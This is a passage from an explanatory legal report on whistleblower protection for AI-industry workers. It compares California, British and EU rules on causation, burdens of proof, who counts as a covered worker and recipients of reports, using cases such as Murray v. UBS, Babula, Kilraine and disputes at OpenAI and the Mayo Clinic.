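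The Second Circuit overturned the verdict for Murray again in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), by two votes to one. It accepted UBS's second objection to the jury instructions, which defined a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. Judge Michael Park thought "tended to" might lead jurors to ask whether whistleblowing generally gets people fired, rather than whether it got Murray fired. He also thought "in any way" might cover effects that made dismissal no more likely, such as a decision to consult a lawyer first.

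Judge Myrna Pérez wrote in dissent that no reasonable juror would read the sentence that way. The jurors' note supports her, since they asked who had taken part in the decision and didn't ask what usually happens to whistleblowers. The ruling cost Murray the award and another $1.77 million for legal bills, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

Murray's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to step in again. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), they counted eight other federal appeals courts that use the definition Park rejected. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025. Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025) reports that his lawyer said they would carry on. More than fourteen years after Murray's dismissal, the case has no known final judgment.

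A worker's chances may therefore depend partly on where she sues. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has used the broader definition, and Kruger quoted it in *Lawson*. An engineer in New York who sues under Sarbanes-Oxley has to show that her report actually helped cause her dismissal.

### Would the company have dismissed her anyway?

Once the engineer has shown that her email contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her even if she had never sent it. This is the same-decision defence, which applies under section 1102.5, SB 53 and Sarbanes-Oxley.

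The Judicial Council of California, which writes model instructions for the state's juries, explains clear and convincing evidence as proof that something is "highly probable". The difference between the two burdens can decide a case. Jurors might think there is a 60 percent chance that the email contributed to her dismissal and a 60 percent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway. She has then proved her part, which only had to be more likely than not, but the company has not proved its part, which had to be highly probable. She wins, even though the jurors think she would probably have lost her job regardless.

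The company also has to prove that it would have dismissed the worker anyway, not just that it had a good reason to. Under the council's instruction on the defence, *CACI No. 4604. Affirmative Defense* (2025), it must show that it would have done so "at that time". If it dismissed her in May, showing that it might have dismissed her by Christmas is not enough.

If the defence succeeds, the worker can get nothing. Borkenheim describes the case of Lampkin, a Los Angeles deputy sheriff who reported an angry encounter with a man who turned out to be a retired deputy. He alleged that the man's friends then arranged to have Lampkin suspended and his home searched. A jury found that his report had contributed to the department's actions, but also that the department would have taken them anyway. It awarded no damages, and in July 2025 an appeals court held that he could not recover his legal fees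 either. SB 53 has the same burdens of proof and, like section 1102.5, allows fees only for a "successful action", so a court would probably reach the same result under that act.

### California's 90-day presumption

A California law that took effect in 2024 makes it easier for some workers to show the link. If an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected activity, the court presumes retaliation unless the employer provides evidence of another reason. According to the bill's author, cited in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 497 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2023), the Labor Commissioner's office had dismissed just over 90 percent of retaliation complaints, largely because workers could not get evidence of their employers' motives.

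The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023) puts the presumption only in section 98.6, which protects people who use their rights under the Labor Code, and in the state's equal pay law. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* also lists it under section 98.6 and not under section 1102.5. But the National Law Review's *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims* (2023) included section 1102.5 among the sections with the presumption, and the committee assumed in its analysis that section 1102.5 already had one.

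An AI worker can probably still use it, because section 98.6 also protects conduct described in the chapter of the code that contains section 1102.5. Robert Gruendel relies on both sections in his case against Figure AI.

| Law | Does the 90-day presumption apply? |
|---|---|
| Labor Code 98.6 (use of Labor Code rights) | Yes |
| Labor Code 1197.5 (equal pay) | Yes |
| Labor Code 1102.5 (reports of violations) | Not in the section itself, but apparently if the worker also sues under 98.6 |
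| SB 53 (AI safety reports) | Not in the act; arguable through 98.6, which covers "any rights" under the code |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No |

The presumption is easy to rebut if the employer has good evidence. In the committee's example, an employer can still dismiss a worker who is caught stealing the day after she complains. The committee also thought that once an employer produces a legitimate reason, the worker must show that it is a pretext. Section 1102.5 does not require this, so a worker with claims under both sections could use section 98.6 to link the complaint to the punishment and section 1102.5 to answer an employer that had both retaliatory and legitimate reasons.

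The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups opposed the presumption because courts already take timing into account. They argued that punishment within 90 days of a complaint can be weak evidence of retaliation if something good happened to the worker in between, such as a raise or a promotion.

### The example email, three weeks later

The company dismissed the engineer 21 days after her email, within the 90 days. If her manager took part in the decision, she can prove that he knew about the email, and the presumption under section 98.6 would link it to the dismissal. Even without the presumption, a jury could infer from the short gap that the email contributed, particularly if her last review was good and the company gave no reason at the time.

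The company would look for something that happened during those three weeks to explain the dismissal. If it lost a large contract and closed her whole team, including colleagues who had never complained, the timing would prove much less. A claim of redundancy would be hard to believe, though, if the company dismissed only her and advertised her job the following month. Internal messages could settle the matter. If a manager wrote "we can't have her putting things like that in email", she would have almost all the evidence she needs.

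Suppose that in February the manager had rated her "below expectations" for missing deadlines and set another review for June. She sent the email in April and was fired in May. The email cannot have caused the bad rating, so the company was already dissatisfied with her work. After *Lawson*, she can accept that and still argue that the email contributed to her firing. The company must then explain why it did not wait for the June review. It would also have trouble defending the firing if other engineers with the same rating kept their jobs.

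The company's case would be much stronger if the manager had asked the personnel department to dismiss her the week before she sent the email. It would be weaker if the review's file history showed edits made after the email arrived. The defence also requires "legitimate, independent reasons", so the reasons given in the review matter. Missed deadlines are independent of her safety reports, but the criticism that she "slows down releases by raising problems" may just describe earlier reports.

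Pfizer won *Han v. Pfizer* even though the federal judge in California accepted that there was evidence of protected reports. Han, a director of compliance analytics at the drug company, had reported possible violations of the federal law against bribing foreign officials, according to MLex's *Pfizer beats former compliance director's US whistleblower lawsuit* (2026). He repeated his concerns when he challenged a notice of underperformance, and Pfizer later dismissed him. The company argued that spotting compliance risks was his job, but the judge rejected that argument.

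Pfizer still won without a trial in June 2026. According to Proskauer's *California Federal Court Grants Employer Summary Judgment Despite Protected Whistleblowing* (2026), Pfizer had years of records from before the employee's reports, with the same criticisms in several evaluations and similar complaints from other people. The engineer's employer has much weaker evidence: one poor review by the manager she complained to.

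*Han* also gives employers a reason to record honest criticism early, which is fair to workers too. A worker with several bad reviews should know that a safety report will not erase those reviews.

### Disputed dismissals at OpenAI and the Mayo Clinic

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on the team that studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written a memo warning that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board. He said the personnel department gave him a formal warning for this, and that when OpenAI fired him in 2024, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

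OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking information. He said the supposed leak was a safety planning document that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. A company spokesperson told the *New York Times* that his security concerns had not led to his departure.

The written warning and any notes of the dismissal meeting would be the most important evidence. If they confirm Aschenbrenner's account, they would show that the memo contributed to his dismissal and make it very hard for OpenAI to argue that it would have dismissed him for the leak alone. The contents of the shared document also matter, as does how OpenAI treated other staff who sent drafts outside the company. OpenAI reportedly dismissed a second researcher at the same time, also for leaking. If that person had shared something similar and had never complained about security,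 OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing. To win under section 1102.5, Aschenbrenner would also have to show that he reasonably believed the memo disclosed a violation of law.

The safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had opposed an "adult mode" for its chatbot, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised, and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation.

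The date of the employee's complaint would help show which account is right. If he complained before she objected to the launch, her objection cannot have prompted his complaint, although it could have influenced OpenAI's response. A court would also want to know who investigated, whether they knew about her objection, and how OpenAI had handled similar accusations against other executives.

She could prove that she never discriminated against anyone and still lose, because OpenAI could have honestly believed the accusation and dismissed her for that reason alone. If her objection to the launch also contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to show, even after proving the accusation true, that it would have dismissed an executive who had done the same thing but raised no concerns. All this assumes that her objection was a protected report.

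A former research director sued the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, in federal court in Minnesota on 6 July 2026. *AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints* (Romero, 2026) summarises the lawsuit. The director says Mayo hired her in December 2023 partly to bring its research into line with federal AI standards, and that she repeatedly warned about patient privacy and about projects that skipped or rushed ethical review. She alleges that one team deleted unfavourable results to hide a 67 percent error rate.

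She reported her concerns to the legal department in February 2025. Within days, she says, Mayo dropped her from leadership meetings, and an engineering director told her that senior leaders had given "marching orders" to get rid of her. In March she received a $7,000 raise and a note of thanks. Weeks later Mayo told her to resign or face consequences in her file. It then put her on a corrective plan that she says relied on year-old events. Mayo eliminated her job while she was on medical leave, in a layoff that she says affected nobody else. Her employment ended on 1 December.

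By her own account, Mayo's explanation at the time was that she was a poor "cultural fit", and its personnel department found that the corrective plan followed company policy. No court has ruled on her claims.

The engineering director's testimony could be decisive, since an order to remove her soon after her report would be direct evidence of retaliation. Records of the layoff would show who proposed it, when, and whether Mayo considered cutting any other job. Mayo can argue that an employer intent on retaliation would not have given her a raise, while she can argue that the raise shows nobody had a serious complaint about her work in March. Her complaint mentions ten other whistleblower reports about the same project, so it would also help to know what happened to the people who made them.

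She faces a harder test than a worker in California. Her whistleblower claim relies on the False Claims Act, a federal law against defrauding the government, which does not use the contributing-factor standard. Courts commonly require a worker to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report. In past cases, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota has even required the report to be the only reason for the punishment. Under that standard, Mayo could win by showing that a genuine concern about her work also played a part, which would not have been enough against Lawson.

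## The same complaint in Britain and the European Union

If the engineer worked in the developer's London office and sent the same email to her manager there, her opinion that the release is dangerous would help her more than in California, because Britain's general whistleblowing law covers dangers as well as breaches of law. In Paris or Berlin, it is less clear that an email to a manager would count as a report at all.

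In any of these cities, she would also start from a stronger position than most American workers. British, French and German employers generally need an acceptable reason to dismiss an employee who has worked for them for a minimum period. Whistleblower law adds to that protection, whereas for many American workers it is the main exception to dismissal at will.

### The British list of wrongdoing

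Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects a worker who discloses information that she reasonably believes "tends to show" one of these things:

- a criminal offence
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to the health or safety of any individual
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of the above

The *Employment Rights Act 2025* added sexual harassment to the list from 6 April 2026. Workers who reported harassment before then had to fit it into another category, such as a danger to health.

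The words "any individual" make the British danger standard much wider than the one in SB 53. The British standard has no threshold of 50 deaths or injuries and no list of qualifying catastrophes. An employee who warned that a chatbot was encouraging one child to harm himself could be protected.

The danger only has to be "likely", and the same word applies to crimes and breaches of legal duty. If a London engineer writes on Wednesday about Friday's release, her employer therefore can't object that nothing had happened yet. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. The evaluator who puts the chance of an attack at 2 percent may still be protected, because she only has to believe that people are probably in danger, not that an attack is probable.

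The category of legal obligations is also wide. It includes contractual duties, so an engineer could report that her company had promised a hospital it would test a model and had not done so. The obligation can arise under British law or the law "of any other country or territory". If SB 53 requires her employer to follow its published framework, the engineer in London can report a breach of that Californian duty and claim protection in a British tribunal. She could do the same with a breach of the EU's AI Act.

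Her manager is an acceptable recipient because the act protects disclosures to the worker's employer and doesn't require the recipient to be able to investigate. The act also treats telling the employer something it already knows as bringing it to the employer's attention, a point that divided California's courts until *Kolla's*.

### Babula and the wrong crime

A British worker can be wrong about the law and still be protected, as the case of a college lecturer named Babula established. In 2004 his students at Waltham Forest College told him that their previous lecturer had used business lessons to teach religion to the Muslim students and had ignored the others. They also said the man had wished for an attack in London like that of 11 September 2001. Babula, an American, contacted the CIA and the FBI, told the college in writing that he had done so, and then went to the London police on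 the agencies' advice.

He believed he was reporting incitement to racial hatred, which was a crime. The chairman of the employment tribunal thought the allegations amounted at most to incitement to religious hatred, which was not then a crime, and threw out the claim. The chairman followed *Kraus*, which had held that a worker could not rely on a legal obligation that did not exist.

In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), Lord Justice Wall of the Court of Appeal rejected that rule, concluding that "a belief may be reasonably held and yet be wrong" (quoted in Mondaq's *Protection when whistle blows but no foul*). The worker must actually hold the belief and a tribunal must find it reasonable, but no crime need have occurred. The judges sent the case back for a rehearing, according to the *Law Society Gazette* (2007). Guy Dehn, then director of the charity Public Concern at Work, told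 the *Gazette* that under the old rule employees had needed legal advice before they blew the whistle.

Under *Babula*, a British worker can be protected even if the offence she suspects does not exist, provided she had good reason to think it did. This goes a little further than the Californian case of Manuel Contreras, the forklift driver who misread the Equal Pay Act, because Contreras had to point to some real legal foundation for his suspicion. An engineer who has read several news stories about a planned AI law and wrongly thinks it is already in force might qualify for protection in Britain. It would be harder for her to qualify if her job included advising the company on AI regulation.

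### Kilraine and the need for facts

Karen Kilraine managed education projects for Wandsworth council in London. In December 2009 she complained in a letter of "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards me, including repeated sidelining". In June 2010 she told a personnel officer by email that her line manager had failed to support her when she raised a concern about child safety at a school. The council suspended her, accused her of making unfounded allegations, and made her redundant in 2011.

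The employment tribunal rejected both messages because it thought they contained allegations, not information. It relied on an earlier case about an insurance broker. The appeal tribunal in that case had said that telling a hospital "The wards have not been cleaned for the past two weeks" gives information, while telling it "You are not complying with Health and Safety requirements" only makes an accusation.

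In the Court of Appeal's *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), Lord Justice Sales said the tribunal had wrongly separated allegations from information, because a statement can be both. The statement needs "sufficient factual content and specificity" to be capable of showing one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing. Kilraine still lost. Her letter was far too vague, since "inappropriate" could mean almost anything. Her email had enough facts, but one manager's unhelpful response did not tend to show that the council had broken a legal duty. Her evidence also didn't suggest that she had a particular duty in mind when she wrote it.

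Sales accepted that context can supply missing facts. If a nurse takes her manager to a ward, points to needles lying around and says he is breaking safety rules, she has made a disclosure. But a worker who relies on context has to explain it in her claim, so that the employer can dispute it.

The engineer's four drafts would be treated much as they are in California. "I am uncomfortable with this launch" has the same defect as Kilraine's letter. "I don't think this model is safe enough to release on Friday" is closer to the bare accusation about the hospital. The email she sent contains plenty of facts: the missing test, the release date and the broken promise.

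Whether those facts tend to show a danger is as debatable as under SB 53. She could argue that releasing an untested model is itself dangerous, as selling an untested medicine would be. Worrying results from earlier models would again strengthen her case.

Her report of a broken obligation is safer, but under *Kilraine* she must have believed at the time that the company had a legal duty to run the test. If no one mentions SB 53 until her lawyer finds it a year later, the tribunal may conclude that she was thinking only about safety.

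### Chesterton and the public interest

A British worker must also reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest. Parliament added this condition in 2013 because an earlier ruling had let employees claim whistleblower protection for complaints about their own contracts.

Mohamed Nurmohamed ran the Mayfair office of Chestertons, a London estate agency. In 2013 the company introduced a commission system based partly on each office's profits. He studied the internal accounts and told the director for London, and later the head of personnel, that the company was understating profits to pay less commission. He said it had misstated £2 million to £3 million of costs and liabilities and that this affected more than 100 senior managers. Chestertons dismissed him that October. It admitted that the dismissal was unfair but denied that he was a whistleblower.

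In the Court of Appeal's *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017), the company argued that a complaint about pay could never become a public matter just because it affected many employees. The charity Public Concern at Work argued that a disclosure is in the public interest if it serves anyone besides the worker who makes it. Lord Justice Underhill rejected both positions. He reasoned that the charity's test would protect a complaint about miscalculated holiday pay as soon as the error affected a second employee. But he did not rule out that a large enough number of affected employees could make such a complaint a public matter.

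He suggested that tribunals consider four factors: how many people the disclosure serves, how important their interests are and how badly the wrongdoing affects them, whether the wrongdoing was deliberate, and who the wrongdoer is. Nurmohamed won because he had reported deliberate misstatements of large sums at a prominent company.

The public interest need not be the worker's main motive; Nurmohamed was most worried about his own commission. A worker who makes a disclosure in bad faith can still win, but the tribunal may cut her compensation by up to 25 percent. An engineer who reported a safety problem to embarrass her manager could therefore recover less than one who reported it out of concern.

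The example email passes this test easily, since a biological weapon could harm people who have never heard of the company. Complaints about working conditions in a safety team are harder to classify. If evaluators object to working through the night because they are tired, the interest is private. If they add that tired evaluators are missing dangerous results, their complaint resembles that of hospital doctors whose long hours put patients at risk, an example that Chestertons' own barrister gave and Underhill accepted.

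### Who is covered, and who can be liable

Red-teamers have better protection in Britain than in California. Section 43K extends "worker" to people supplied by an agency or another third party, as long as they did not largely set their own terms. The developer counts as the employer if it substantially determined those terms. A biologist supplied by a staffing firm who works on terms set by the developer can therefore bring a claim against the developer without proving that she is its employee.

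A biologist with her own consultancy and several clients is in a weaker position. The extended definition includes some contractors who work away from the developer's premises, but generally not people who run their own business and have the developer as a client. Job applicants outside the National Health Service have no protection. Protect, the whistleblowing charity formerly called Public Concern at Work, intervened in *Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* to argue for a wider rule, but the Court of Appeal left the matter to Parliament.

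Under the rule on recipients, an employee of an independent testing firm can report a failure to the developer if she reasonably believes it is mainly the developer's, and her own firm is not allowed to punish her for doing so. But if the developer responds by cancelling the firm's contract, she usually still has no claim against the developer.

Section 47B of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* protects workers against harm short of dismissal and lets them sue colleagues as well as the company. If the manager takes the engineer off every evaluation in response to her email, he can be personally liable. The company can be liable too, even if nobody above him knew, but it has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent that kind of treatment.

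### The main reason for a dismissal

British law requires a stronger link between the report and a dismissal than California law does. An employee has to show that her disclosure was the only or principal reason she was dismissed. If the company dismissed her mainly for missed deadlines and partly for the email, she would lose this claim in Britain but could still win in California.

The rule for lesser harm is easier to meet. In *Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that a disclosure need only have materially influenced the employer's treatment of the worker. Because the stricter rule applies only to the dismissal of employees, an agency red-teamer whose contract the developer ends can use the easier test. A permanent evaluator who is dismissed has to prove more, and that difference is hard to justify.

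An employer can still be liable when the manager who dismisses a whistleblower doesn't know the real reason for the dismissal. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), a line manager responded to an employee's disclosures by building a false case about her performance, and another manager believed it and dismissed her. The UK Supreme Court held that the disclosures were the real reason for the dismissal, because a person above her in the hierarchy had hidden that reason by inventing another. The engineer's case would raise the same issue if her manager had made up the criticism that led the vice-president to dismiss her.

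There is no cap on compensation for a worker who wins. A dismissed worker can also ask for interim relief, which can keep her pay going until the hearing, but she has to ask very soon after the dismissal.

### Reform proposals in Britain

A review the British government published in July 2025 found that people regarded the terms "reasonable belief", "public interest" and "worker" as vague, according to BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review highlighting areas for future reform*. One suggestion was to extend protection to excluded groups such as job applicants. Hill Dickinson's *Whistleblowing government backed research questions effectiveness of current whistleblowing framework* lists other suggestions, including reversing the burden of proof and creating a separate body to investigate retaliation.

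In an open letter, supporters of Protect (2025) backed a legal duty on all employers to investigate whistleblowers' concerns. Major employers, such as those with at least 50 staff or a turnover of £10 million, would also have to set up internal reporting channels. The duty to investigate may be more useful to an AI evaluator than another rule about compensation, because it addresses the missing test as well as her job.

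The government's consultation on the whole framework opened on 12 October 2026 and closes on 8 January 2027. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026) also seeks views on paying rewards to people who report economic crime to the Serious Fraud Office. Such rewards could matter to an employee who finds that her company has lied to investors about safety, but they are unlikely to matter to one who has found only that a model is dangerous.

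### The EU Directive

Workers in the EU rely on Directive 2019/1937, usually called the Whistleblower Directive. It sets minimum rules that each member state must put into its own law, so a worker in Paris sues under French law.

The Directive uses a violation standard, covering breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, consumer protection, data protection, network security and financial services. A breach can include conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of a rule. Splitting a training run to stay below a legal threshold might be an example. The worker may report a reasonable suspicion that a breach has occurred or is very likely to occur. She needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the Directive covers it.

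These minimum requirements don't cover a danger that breaks no rule, but member states can go further. France's 2016 whistleblower law, as amended in 2022, protects people who report a "threat or harm to the general interest". An engineer in Paris could argue that a model able to help build a biological weapon is such a threat even if its release is legal.

The Directive covers far more people than SB 53. Besides employees, it protects self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, former workers, and people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It also protects job applicants who learned of the breach during recruitment, and colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of the worker's report. California's law excludes a biologist with her own consultancy, and Britain's probably does too. She could bring a claim in France or Germany if the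 developer cancelled her contract because she reported a breach.

The rule on proof also favours workers more than any of the American or British rules. Once the worker shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the court must presume retaliation. The employer must prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". The Directive's preamble says the employer should show that its action was not linked to the report. Unlike California's 90-day presumption, this one has no time limit, and the employer cannot rebut it just by producing evidence of another reason.

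### An email to a manager in Paris or Berlin

Private employers with at least 50 workers must set up an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and, within three months of acknowledging it, tell the worker what they have done about it. The channel must keep the worker's identity confidential, and an impartial person or department must follow up on the report.

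The Directive gives internal and external reports equal standing. Governments should encourage workers to report internally if the company can deal with the problem and the workers do not fear retaliation, but a worker may go straight to a public authority. Going to the press is a last resort, mainly for cases in which official channels have failed or the public is in imminent danger.

It is not entirely clear whether the engineer's email is an internal report. The Directive defines internal reporting broadly, as communicating information on breaches within an organisation, and an email to a manager plainly fits that definition. But the Directive's conditions for protection refer to reports through the required channels, so a manager who does not run such a channel may be the wrong recipient.

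Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report to a designated internal or external office, and those who go public in certain circumstances. Its wording does not seem to cover an email to an ordinary line manager. The engineer in Berlin would still have other arguments, because the German Civil Code forbids employers to punish employees for lawfully exercising their rights, and she may have general protection against unjustified dismissal. But she might lose the presumption of retaliation, which is the most valuable part of the whistleblower law.

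French law allows workers to report to a direct or indirect superior if their organisation is too small to need a formal procedure. Most frontier developers are larger than that, so their staff would be safer using the formal procedure.

This is an odd result for a law meant to encourage internal reporting, because the manager is the person most likely to stop Friday's release. The reporting office has seven days just to acknowledge the message. The engineer in Berlin can avoid choosing between them by sending the same email to both.

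### The AI Act and the August 2026 date

The EU's AI Act of 2024 now makes it easier to connect a safety complaint with EU law. Under Article 87, the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*). Before this took effect on 2 August 2026, reports of AI Act breaches were not automatically protected, although a report could qualify if it also concerned an area such as product safety or personal data.

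The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone many of the act's rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The proposal would not postpone Article 87, but delaying the other rules would still affect whistleblowers indirectly, because a worker cannot easily report a breach of a rule that does not yet apply.

The duties most important to the engineer's complaint apply to companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These duties have covered new models since August 2025. The act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU. If her company skips the biological-weapons test before releasing such a model in Europe,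 she has good grounds to report a breach of the act. Unlike in California, she does not need a published promise to make this argument, although the promise helps show that the company considered the test necessary.

Some member states may be late in updating their whistleblower laws to cover the AI Act, according to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu. A delay should matter little in France, where whistleblower law covers any violation of EU law. The German act covers only the subjects on a list. If a country's list omitted the AI Act, a worker could argue that Article 87 protects them anyway, because it is part of a regulation and regulations apply directly. A court would have to decide whether that binds a private employer, since a directive alone does not.

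### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. A worker can stay anonymous while reporting in any official EU language and exchanging messages with the office. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the tool covers providers of general-purpose models and the AI systems that the office supervises directly.

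The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can deal with the case. It aims to report back within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the warning that legal protection would extend to AI Act reports only from 2 August 2026. That was more than eight months after the tool opened, so early users had to rely mainly on secrecy.

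A report through the tool is an external report, and the Directive allows the engineer to make one without telling her manager first. The AI Office's complaints tool is separate, and Latvijas Banka describes it as open to everyone but not anonymous. A report through either tool is unlikely to stop a release planned for Friday.

### The Code of Practice

In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose models can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

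Under that chapter, a signatory must write and follow a safety framework and assess certain risks, including the risk that its models could help with biological weapons. It must also promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's examples include telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy, acting on internal reports, and not retaliating against people who publish information about systemic risks or give it to authorities, if they have reasonable grounds to believe it is true. Retaliation here includes dismissal, demotion, legal action and bad evaluations.

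This goes further than the Directive in one way, because it covers information about a risk even if nobody has broken a rule. But it mentions only giving that information to authorities or publishing it, not warning a manager. A company that fired the engineer for her email could argue that it had complied with the wording of that example, though it would have difficulty explaining how the dismissal promoted a healthy risk culture.

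The code also gives her no right to sue. It is an arrangement between developers and regulators, and a developer could argue that the code's examples are only illustrative. The code is mainly useful to her as evidence. If her company signed it and wrote the biological-weapons test into its framework, she can more easily show why she believed that skipping the test broke the AI Act.

### California, Britain and the EU compared

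The table applies to a worker whose employer is large enough to be covered by SB 53 and has a model that falls under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. The last column shows the Directive's minimum protection, which national law may exceed.

| | California | Britain | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to a manager only | Protected | Protected | Uncertain unless the manager is part of the official channel |
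| Danger, with no breach of law | Only catastrophic risks, reported by covered employees | Danger to any individual | Not protected, though France covers threats to the general interest |
| Skipped test that the framework promised | Strong | Strong, if she believed there was a legal duty | Strong, as a breach of the AI Act |
| Red-teamer supplied by an agency | Depends on who controls her work | Usually protected | Protected |
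| Red-teamer with her own business | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | Protected |
| Link between report and dismissal | Contributing factor, then the employer must prove it would have dismissed her anyway | Only or principal reason, for employees | Presumed, unless the employer proves justified grounds |

An employee who has found a danger but no broken rule is best protected in London, provided her warning contains facts and was the main reason for her dismissal. A freelance red-teamer is best protected in the EU, but her report must concern a breach of EU law, and she should send it to the official channel. The engineer with the example email is still well protected in California, because her manager is clearly an acceptable recipient, the broken promise violates a statute, and the email does not have to be the main reason she lost her job.

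## Why insiders often recognise their position late

In California, an engineer who emails a safety complaint to her manager may be a protected whistleblower from that moment, but she may learn this only when she talks to a lawyer after her dismissal. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) thinks such late discoveries are common. Its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) claims that many employees do not know their company has a reporting system "until it is too late".

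An engineer can know all about her company's hotline without knowing that a statute covers an email to her manager. No published survey appears to have asked AI workers whether they know this, so the evidence has to come from narrower questions.

### What AI workers know about reporting

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies. On its campaign page, *AI Companies*, it concluded that a large share of them did not know about or understand their companies' internal whistleblowing systems. The page does not give the number of people interviewed, the questions or a percentage. AIWI campaigns for better reporting systems, and people with a bad experience may have been more willing to talk to it.

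*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) includes anonymous survey answers. One respondent felt poorly informed about the company's procedures and uncomfortable asking about them. Another "had no knowledge of available whistleblower mechanisms" in government and believed that using one would have breached confidentiality agreements. That belief was probably wrong, at least for reports to the SEC, because an SEC rule forbids companies to use such agreements to block reports of possible securities violations. A handful of quotations can't establish how common this mistake is.

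AIWI and Coventry University have designed a larger survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns people could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. AIWI asks about industry details to filter out people who do not work in the industry. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer. The results should provide the first real figures, although volunteers may not be typical of all staff. AIWI was still collecting answers in June 2026.

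### Most concerns start inside the organisation

In research on other industries, 52 percent of whistleblowers first told their line manager and 22 percent told higher management, according to figures published by Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors. By the third attempt, 35 percent went outside the organisation and 25 percent filed a formal grievance.

In *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips studied 868 cases from a British whistleblower advice line. They followed people who raised the same concern several times, whereas earlier researchers had mostly treated whistleblowing as a single decision to speak or stay silent. They mention an earlier suggestion that managers can inadvertently turn people into whistleblowers by how they respond. This could happen to the engineer if she thought she was asking about a test schedule and her manager treated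 the question as an attack.

These callers are not typical of all workers. PCaW's *Whistleblowing the inside story* explains that some ring the line when they first notice a problem and others much later, but all are unsure whether or how to raise it. A worker whose manager fixes the problem the same day has no reason to call, and neither does one who never suspects that whistleblower law applies to her.

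Internal reports were less common in a sample of famous cases. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report internally, and more than 80 percent made their last one externally. Reporting to a manager rarely makes a whistleblower famous, so the sample probably understates how many people start there.

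In 2010 Kesselheim and colleagues published interviews with whistleblowers from American pharmaceutical fraud cases. Of the 22 who had worked for the companies involved, 18 had first tried to fix the problem internally. Most had apparently set out to get a problem corrected, as the engineer has, but this is little evidence of what they knew about their rights.

The most direct evidence about legal knowledge comes from Britain, where research found that people often misunderstand what whistleblowing protection means or how to qualify for it, according to Grant Thornton's *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*. Workers in the United States probably understand their protection no better, because British law is simpler than the American patchwork.

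Taken together, the studies make it likely that many AI workers complain to a manager without thinking about whistleblower law. They do not show how many of those workers have legal protection, or how many learn about it too late to use it.

### Workers who knew early

Some workers learn about the law well before they lose their jobs. Attaullah Baig, the former WhatsApp security manager, complained to the SEC and then filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department before Meta dismissed him. Manuel Contreras, the forklift driver, talked to a state official and printed out guidance on the Equal Pay Act before his employer sent him home.

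Even Baig may have been late for part of his case. He says the retaliation began in 2022, but Sarbanes-Oxley gives a worker only 180 days to complain about each act of retaliation. By the time he filed, the early poor ratings were too old to support separate claims, though he could still use them as background evidence.

Other workers make the opposite mistake and assume they have more protection than they do. An engineer in Texas who has heard that "whistleblowers are protected" may send her manager a blunt warning about a legal but dangerous release, then discover that no statute covers it. This mistake can do more harm than the first, because she may take a risk she would otherwise have avoided.

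### Why the law is easy to miss

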